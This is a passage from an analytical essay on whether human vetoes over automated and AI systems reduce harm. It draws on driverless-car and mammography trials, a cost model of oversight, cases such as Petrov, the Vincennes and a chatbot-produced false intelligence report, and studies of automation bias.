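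An independent study also found that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's cars are probably safer than the average driver on the roads where they operate.

That conclusion has limits. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's announcement in September that at least 841 people had avoided injury assumes that human drivers would otherwise have driven all of those miles, but some passengers might have taken a bus.

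### Mammography with AI

The Swedish mammography trial tested a decision-support system. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as usual. In the other, an AI system scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones.

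Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

The trial tested a reduction in human checking. For most women, the software's score replaced the second radiologist, and the screening still caught more cancers. A radiologist still read every image and decided whether to call the woman back, so the trial cannot show whether the software would do better or worse alone. An army with equally good evidence about its own software could learn from the trial that two human checks are not always better than one.

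### What a fair comparison needs

Both comparisons are persuasive because researchers could match the conditions, agree on what counted as an error, find out what happened, and collect enough cases.

Comparing error rates under matched conditions can reverse the result. Suppose the automated gun wrongly fires on 1 vehicle in 1,000 at desert gates and 5 in 1,000 at city gates, while sentries wrongly fire on 0.5 and 4. The sentries are better in both places. But if 90 per cent of the gun's traffic is in the desert and 90 per cent of the sentries' traffic is in the city, the gun's overall rate is 1.4 per 1,000 and the sentries' is 3.65. An army that compared only the overall rates would replace the sentries with a gun that makes more errors at both kinds of gate.

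The Swedish trial avoided this by assigning women at random. Waymo could not assign its journeys at random, so it adjusted the benchmark. The adjustment matters because drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Waymo's cars in Phoenix would appear to have 92 per cent fewer injury crashes if they were compared with San Francisco's drivers, but they have 71 per cent fewer than drivers in Phoenix.

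The definition of an error can matter just as much. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems, cites an analysis of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. That analysis found 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than for human drivers, but only 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police.

People do not agree on what to count as an error in the use of weapons. A strike that kills a civilian can be lawful if the commander expected the military gain to outweigh the harm, so an error in the ordinary sense may not be a violation. Failing to fire at a real attacker is also an error, and it can kill the people the weapon was protecting. A fair comparison would have to report both mistaken strikes and failures to fire, as the Swedish trial reported both missed cancers and false alarms. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*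 similarly criticises the assumption that reliability is a simple measure.

Researchers also need to know the true outcome. The radiologists' mistakes came to light because a missed cancer usually grows until a doctor finds it. In war, often nobody checks the outcome. The drones that Ukraine reportedly sent out in 2024 transmitted nothing back, and the Pentagon has still not published its findings on Minab. Armies may also record the people they kill as enemies unless someone proves otherwise, which makes both soldiers and machines look more accurate than they are.

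Finally, comparing rates of rare errors requires many cases. If soldiers chose the wrong target in 2 per cent of engagements and a machine did so in 1 per cent, an army would need about 2,300 independent engagements by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need more for the machine if the machine's units shared the same errors. By comparison, the Patriot missile system had 11 engagements in Iraq in 2003.

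Armies can compare soldiers and machines more reliably in exercises, where they control the conditions and know who everyone is. They could send both through the same mock village and count how often each shot an actor playing a civilian. Heller thinks such training suits machines better, because they can repeat it endlessly and because no exercise can make a soldier truly afraid of dying. Without that fear, soldiers could perform better in exercises than they would in combat. The results may also overstate how well machines would perform if the real village differs from the mock one.

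### An enemy who adapts

In war, even a fair comparison between humans and machines can go out of date, because the enemy has a reason to make the weapon fail. Other drivers don't usually try to make a Waymo crash, and tumours don't adapt to a hospital's new software. But an enemy who learns that an automated gun never fires on ambulances can put soldiers in one, and if the army then reprograms the gun to distrust ambulances, the gun will kill more patients.

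Tricks that would not fool a human guard can fool a machine. Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test in which DARPA engineers trained a system to detect people by showing it marines walking around. They then challenged eight marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of them.

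Enemies deceive people too, with camouflage, dummy tanks and false surrenders. Soldiers who hear about a trick can start looking for it the same day. A machine may need new software first, but the update can then protect every copy at once. Deception would therefore raise the error rates of both soldiers and machines, and an army cannot know beforehand which rate would rise more.

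## When a human veto prevents harm and when it adds to it

An army that cannot tell whether its soldiers or its machines make fewer mistakes can have the machine propose each action and a person decide whether to block it. Someone who only has a veto can prevent an attack but cannot start one. A veto can still cost lives, even if the officer using it catches most of the machine's errors, because an officer who stops an automated gun from firing on a delivery van may also stop it from firing on a truck bomb.

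### The condition for a useful veto

Whether a veto reduces harm depends on six quantities:

- e, the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong
- d, the share of wrong proposals that the overseer vetoes
- f, the share of right proposals that the overseer vetoes
- W, the cost of carrying out a wrong action
- M, the cost of blocking a right one
- D, the cost of delay per proposal

For an average proposal, the veto saves edW by stopping wrong actions. It costs (1 − e)fM by blocking right ones, plus D for the time the check takes. The veto therefore reduces harm if

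edW > (1 − e)fM + D

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals, and the overseer vetoes 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones, with no delay cost. The result depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong:

| Share of proposals that are wrong (e) | Wrong actions stopped | Right actions blocked | The veto helps if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | W is more than about 3.2M |
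| 0.5% | 3 of 5 | 99.5 of 995 | W is more than about 33M |

The overseer is equally skilled in both rows, but the better machine leaves far fewer errors to catch and slightly more right actions to block. To keep the threshold at 3.2M with the better machine, the overseer would have to block just under 1 per cent of right actions instead of 10 per cent, while still catching 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

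If delay costs nothing, the condition can also take this form:

W/M > [(1 − e)/e] × (f/d)

The part in square brackets is the odds that a proposal is right, 19 to 1 for the worse machine and 199 to 1 for the better one. The fraction f/d, here one sixth, shows how poorly the overseer tells right proposals from wrong ones. An overseer who vetoed at random would block both equally often, so f/d would be 1. The veto would then help only if the machine's average proposal did more harm than good, in which case the army should switch the machine off.

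In both rows, most of the overseer's vetoes are mistakes. With the worse machine, 30 of 125 vetoes are correct (24 per cent), and with the better one only 3 of 102.5 (about 3 per cent). If a wrong action does ten times as much harm as blocking a right one, the overseer of the worse machine still does a lot of good. But a commander who reviewed these vetoes might conclude that the overseer was useless and tell them to interfere less.

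Delay raises both thresholds. If the delay from each check causes a loss of a twentieth of M, W has to exceed about 4.8M with the worse machine and about 50M with the better one.

The condition treats errors as separate events, which can make a veto look less useful than it is. If many weapons share a fault, an overseer who notices the first error can halt all of them, as American commanders partly did with the Patriots in 2003. Also, d can be much lower for some errors, such as a mistake in a record that the overseer and the machine both use, than for others.

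### Planned strikes and air defence

In a planned strike on a building, M is usually small, because if an overseer wrongly blocks the strike, officers can look at newer images and attack the next day. W can be enormous. The strike at Minab killed scores of children, and postponing it would probably have done the American military very little harm. Under those conditions, an overseer would be worth having even if they vetoed many sound targets.

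Some planned strikes are more urgent. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away within the hour, so M includes whatever its missile then hits. A commander may also want to hit many targets at once, before the enemy can react. But these reasons for speed apply much more to a launcher than to an office building, and an army could require a slower check for buildings without slowing other strikes.

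In air defence, M can be as large as the loss of a ship. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship never fired back. Fourteen months later the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner with 290 people aboard. If M were 37 deaths and W were 290, a wrong action would kill about eight times as many people as blocking a right one. The overseer in the table would then save lives when the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but cause more deaths than it prevents when the machine is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time.

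That comparison is crude, since many missiles miss and a commander has more to consider than the number of deaths. Delay is also more dangerous in air defence. If a missile is 30 seconds from the ship and the overseer takes a minute to decide, approval comes too late and has the same effect as a veto.

### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known case of a person catching a machine's error happened in a bunker south of Moscow on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty when the country's new early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov decided within minutes that the alarm was false. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that he chose not to alert his superiors,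 but Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

Petrov could make this judgement because he knew things the software did not take into account. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Soviet ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing. He also had a few minutes to decide, because missiles from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive. He caught the error before the warning had travelled up the chain of command, but he said he was not sure he was right until 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

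Petrov did not control any missiles. Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, and they might have waited for the radars too. He may therefore not have prevented a nuclear war, but he did remove one way it could have started.

The episode is also weak evidence of how reliable such vetoes are. The United States never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so an officer who dismissed every Cold War alarm would always have been right. Petrov's decision shows that a person can catch a machine's false alarm, but it doesn't show how often he would have dismissed a real one. Petrov thought that his colleagues, who had only military training, might have passed the warning on, so the veto may have depended on the luck of who was on duty.

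### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public information and classified intercepts, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. CNN could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

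Officials caught the problem very late. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's story, in which four sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two sources said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials only then looked closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. They called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

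Keating points out that CNN did not explain how officials found the error. It probably helped that preparing to board a ship takes time, and that officers had one ship to consider, compared with more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. It probably also helped that they could compare the report with the intelligence behind it. Blocking the operation by mistake would have done little harm, because a cargo ship is slow and the navy could have followed it while analysts checked.

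The same check would have been easier at the analyst's desk. The formatting made the error less likely to be caught later, because officers who received the report saw what looked like a colleague's work and had no obvious reason to ask about a chatbot. Overseers cannot correct for a machine's weaknesses if they don't know a machine was involved. Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but the officers who acted on the report were trusting an official document.

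Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

All of these accounts rest on CNN's anonymous sources. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a judgement about what China would have done. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and Ynet reports that the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The incident also has the same limitation as Petrov's. Officials caught this false report, but nobody outside the military knows how many other reports written with AI have led to operations without anyone checking them.

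### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

Unlike Petrov, who rejected a machine's false warning, sailors on the *Vincennes* had correct data from a machine and acted on something else. Writers nonetheless cite the *Vincennes* case both for and against relying on automation. The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team used recordings from the ship's computers to compare what the crew remembered with what their screens had shown.

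On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The airliner was 27 minutes behind schedule and heading towards the ship. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship fired two missiles at it. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible air threat for less than four of those minutes. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed. The ship turned sharply to keep the other pointed at the boats, throwing books and equipment off the desks in the control room.

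The first error was misidentifying the airliner. Aircraft answer a radio signal with a code, and some codes are military. A sailor read these codes with a device that covered only the area he selected by hand. He selected the area around the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and did not move it for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner flew on. The device then briefly displayed a military code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport. The sailor announced that the aircraft was an F-14, a type of fighter Iran had recently moved there. The ship's main computer system never linked a military code to the airliner and recorded its civilian code throughout.

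The crew reported the aircraft's altitude correctly until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began to say that it was descending, and he reportedly ended up shouting. The recordings show that it was climbing steadily and had reached 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship. Investigators could not fully explain the mistake. They suggested that he might have confused altitude with distance, which was falling, or that under stress he had fitted the data to his belief that an F-14 was attacking.

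Rogers relied on an experienced officer to advise him on air threats. This officer had the correct altitude on his console, but he passed on the petty officer's reports without checking it. He testified that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Another officer had stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, crew members concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, though the ship's tactical officer did not remember hearing them say so. The captain of the *Sides* judged that it was no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship.

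The physicist Mark Gubrud began calling for a ban on autonomous weapons because of the shootdown. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, he accepts that human error seems to have decided the outcome but also blames "excessive reliance on complex automated systems" under time pressure. The inquiry's findings partly support this view. Once a sailor had entered the aircraft into the system as an F-14, the crew gave that label more weight, even though it came from a person. Fogarty also noted that the Navy's weapons could often reach further and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target.

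The record points more to human error than to a failure of the Aegis combat system. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if the system had been his only source of tactical information. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* drew the same conclusion from leaked findings. The Navy had an interest in defending an expensive system, but data from the *Sides* and other intelligence confirmed what the recordings showed.

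Even so, the crew's error was a failure to use correct data, and only loosely an example of algorithm aversion. The crew did not exactly reject the machine's advice, because Aegis never recommended firing or holding fire and could not identify types of aircraft. There is also no sign that the air-warfare officer read the correct altitude and refused to believe it, since he did not look at it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, because it reached Rogers only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label the ship would have treated the aircraft as hostile, since it came from a military airfield,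 flew straight at the ship and ignored repeated warnings. (The pilot was probably not listening to the frequency.)

If Crowe is right, a fully autonomous *Vincennes* might also have fired. A machine with a rule to attack any aircraft that met those conditions would have attacked the airliner even with an exact altitude reading. The case therefore only weakly supports the claim that removing people would have been safer, though it better supports the narrower claim that people in a crisis can discard good information that a machine has given them.

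Rogers had also moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, and a less experienced officer took over the old post. Crist wrote that this reorganisation in effect removed a second check on the reports reaching the captain. He issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, agreed.

The crew's mistakes also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first statement, that the plane was diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing. Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A clearer display would have helped most, because Rogers could have seen in a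 second or two that the aircraft was climbing.

### Judges with risk scores

Individual cases cannot show how often people are right when they override a machine, so researchers have studied large numbers of decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines felony sentencing in Virginia, where in the early 2000s courts began giving judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The state hoped to keep low-risk offenders out of prison without endangering the public, but judges could ignore the score.

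The scores lengthened sentences for defendants who scored high and shortened them for those who scored low, as Stevenson and Doleac had reported in a 2019 version of the paper. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version also found no detectable fall in incarceration.

Part of the reason was that when judges departed from the recommendations, they were consistently lenient towards young defendants, although young people are more likely to reoffend and the score counted youth as a risk. If the only aim is to predict crime, these overrides were errors. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame.

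Other researchers may therefore have overestimated how badly judges predict. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated from New York bail records that following an algorithm could cut crime by people awaiting trial by up to 25 per cent without jailing more of them. This estimate is more convincing than a similar one for sentencing would be, because bail law gives judges less room to pursue other aims.

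The same problem affects f in the veto condition. An officer who refuses a lawful strike on a sleeping soldier has made an error only if the army's sole aim is to kill lawful targets.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

Medicine allows a cleaner test because a patient either has a collapsed lung or does not. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues asked 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various conditions. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

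The AI was more accurate than about two thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their readings. Radiologists also took somewhat longer when they had the AI's help.

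Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes when using the AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own opinion, and they treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. A radiologist who sees a faint shadow and then learns that the AI suspects a tumour may become much more confident, even though the AI is reacting to the same shadow. The researchers calculated that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either a person or the AI rather than to both.

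### Human-AI combinations in general

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, gathered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared people working with AI to people alone and to AI alone. To combine different kinds of task, they expressed each result in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Average difference |
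|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 better |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | 0.23 worse |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 better |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | 0.54 worse |

People usually did better with AI help than without it, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, their involvement usually made the results worse than the AI's alone. This is probably because someone who is better at a task is also better at judging when to trust advice about it. Losses were concentrated in tasks where participants chose between options, as a person does when approving or rejecting a target.

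Most of these experiments measured accuracy and counted every error equally, so their results do not settle whether a veto is worthwhile. With the worse machine in the earlier example, the veto reduces the share of correct outcomes from 95 to 88.5 per cent, but it still reduces harm if a wrong action does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as blocking a right one. That ratio is often high for planned strikes, so a less accurate combination of human and machine can be the better choice there.

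### What newer systems have changed

The AI in most of those experiments was much weaker than today's. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested a stronger model, GPT-4, with 50 doctors working on difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those using only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, but the doctors who could use it mostly did not benefit from its better answers.

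A different way of working reduced this loss. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI system each assess a case independently. The system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent without AI. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, not significantly different from either group. People can evidently learn more from a machine if they see the reasons for a disagreement, but the clinicians in this experiment showed no sign of improving on the machine.

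Newer research also supports dividing the work between people and AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this in an online fact-checking experiment. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people. Showing those people the AI's prediction barely improved the results. The Swedish mammography trial used a milder version, in which a second radiologist read only the high-risk images.

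An army could copy this by asking officers to check only the targets that its software rates as uncertain. They would then have more time for each one, which reduces the harm from delay and should help them spot errors. But this works only if the software usually reports low confidence when it is wrong. Software that relied on the outdated record at Minab could have reported complete confidence. An enemy can also try to make a false target look convincing.

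Software can also check a person's decisions, rather than the reverse. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool that reviewed their decisions and warned them about possible mistakes, but they could ignore it. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients did not report significantly better outcomes. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study.

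This resembles the warning software that Ramos wanted after the shooting in Khost. A mistaken warning does little harm if the officer has a moment to check it. The function that Palantir added to Maven after Minab could work the same way.

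## Why overseers approve wrong machine decisions

A veto prevents harm only if the overseer uses it when the machine is wrong, and overseers often approve wrong decisions. They may defer to the machine or stop paying attention. They may have too little time, too little practice to judge what they see, or no information except what the machine gives them. An army that wants better overseers has to know which of these problems it has. Training can teach an officer who trusts a screen too much to doubt it, but it can't give an officer more time when a decision must be made in two seconds.

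### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a classic paper on automation in factories and power stations, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a process because they think its operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from the machine is the hardest part of an operator's job, and automation removes the practice it requires. Physical skills and knowledge of how an industrial plant behaves both fade without use. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching an automated plant has to act in an emergency without that preparation.

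Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for a person to reliably tell which of a computer's decisions are wrong when engineers installed it because it makes better decisions than people.

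Her essay explains how conscientious people can fail as overseers, but it does not measure how often they do. She also knew of an automated plant with the opposite problem, where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

### Deference in the cockpit

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people defer to a machine. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons when they passed points on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report for NASA, that the researchers told these students the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out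 of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid caused errors that students without it almost never made, but the students who had it did better overall. Their average score was very close to the 88 out of 100 they would have scored by always following it. They corrected between five and six of its 12 mistakes but got about five events wrong that it had handled correctly.

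The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Their deference seems to have come from feeling that the job was no longer theirs. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (correlation 0.66). Skitka told Aviation Today (2000) that people like to take short cuts. She and her colleagues also suggested that people treat computers as authorities and slack off when working with them, as they do in groups.

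Professionals also defer to machines. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Before the flight, researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire to check for. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not justify doing so.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found something similar in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the right answer only about 20 per cent of the time, and the most experienced about 45 per cent. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study, by contrast, gave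 an AI's predictions too little weight. Both results can be true, because someone may undervalue a program's probabilities in general and still accept a definite rating that is wrong.

Deferring to the machine is sometimes the right policy. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Georgetown University researcher Lauren Kahn gives the example of the F/A-18, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it better than they do. The manual tells them to "remain out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. Kahn concludes that a person in the loop can create "a false sense of security".

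### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals, of which 990 are right, and an officer who judges each one independently is right 90 per cent of the time. The officer will disagree with nine of the ten wrong proposals and with 99 of the right ones, so the machine will be right in 11 of every 12 disagreements. An officer who knows these figures and wants to be right as often as possible should therefore approve every proposal, including the ten wrong ones. If the machine were right only 80 per cent of the time, the same officer would be right in about 69 per cent of disagreements.

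An officer who defers to a more accurate machine is not showing automation bias, because its accuracy justifies the trust. But if a wrong strike does more than 11 times as much harm as blocking a right one, the army needs the officer to veto the strike anyway and must tell the officer to do so.

When errors are rare, overseers also get little practice at catching them. An officer who checks 20 proposals a day sees a mistake about every five days if the machine errs once in 100 times, but only about every 14 years if it errs once in 100,000. Experiments suggest that steady accuracy also makes people less vigilant. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

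A modest improvement in the machine can therefore make the outcome worse. Suppose a machine's error rate falls from 5 to 3 per cent, but its overseer relaxes and catches only 20 per cent of the errors instead of 60. The number of uncaught errors in 1,000 proposals rises from 20 to 24. A large enough improvement avoids this problem. If the error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, only five errors get through even if the overseer catches none.

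### The West Point experiment

Until recently, almost nobody had tested automation bias on military tasks. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal publication 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

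In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so these figures measure how readily people took advice, not how often it misled them.

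In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants identified each aircraft by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds.

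The adviser was an AI or a human analyst. Participants were told that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random. In some rounds participants received no advice and could not change their answer. Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones a feature was completely hidden and participants could not check the advice.

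| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of wrong-advice rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are misleading because the 516 and 1,592 rounds seem to include both correct and wrong advice. They are about as many rounds as the survey would have produced with AI advice of any kind. The last row is a better measure because people can follow wrong advice only if they receive it. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views on AI. Cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but both rates are about twice the headline figures.

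The same correction makes the figures for correct advice look odd. If about half the rounds had correct advice, both groups failed to switch in roughly nine out of ten of those rounds. So many people are unlikely to have distrusted the AI. The count probably includes everyone whose first answer was already right and so had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups, but these figures cannot support that conclusion.

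The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, which is some evidence that ability does not explain all of it.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the rest, though they say they cannot prove it. Their model gives little support to the idea that training helps by giving cadets more background in AI, since people with more of that background were no less likely to follow wrong advice after controlling for group. Cadets also differ from other students in ways unrelated to training, starting with their choice to apply to a military academy. The public answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before chatbots became popular,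 and the cadets answered three years later.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. Giving more weight to a better-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so this habit made the cadets easier to mislead.

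The participants were students taking a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. They were not tired, no lives were at stake, and the task was too short for them to get bored. The survey also could not test whether participants would miss something the AI failed to mention, because they always gave their own answer before seeing any advice.

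### Attention and the Uber crash

The main task of the operator in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 was to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had been in the car for about 19 minutes. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip and was looking towards it. The NTSB found that she looked up about one second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and that the steering wheel began to turn 0.02 seconds before impact.

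The trade magazine ISHN reports that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. At 39 miles per hour, a car travels about 57 feet per second, and an alert driver needs roughly 160 feet to react and stop. A driver who noticed Herzberg 2.8 seconds before the crash could therefore just have stopped in time, but no driver could have stopped with only one second left.

Habit is a better explanation for this crash than Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which does not apply because the operator had been driving for less time than that and was distracted throughout the trip. An operator who takes many trips on which the car makes no serious mistake learns that looking away has no consequences. The NTSB blamed the operator's distraction but also named Uber's weak supervision of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Uber had also reduced the crew of each test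 car from two people to one.

A second person might have objected to the phone but would not necessarily have watched the road better. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the second student was told to help monitor the instruments. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone.

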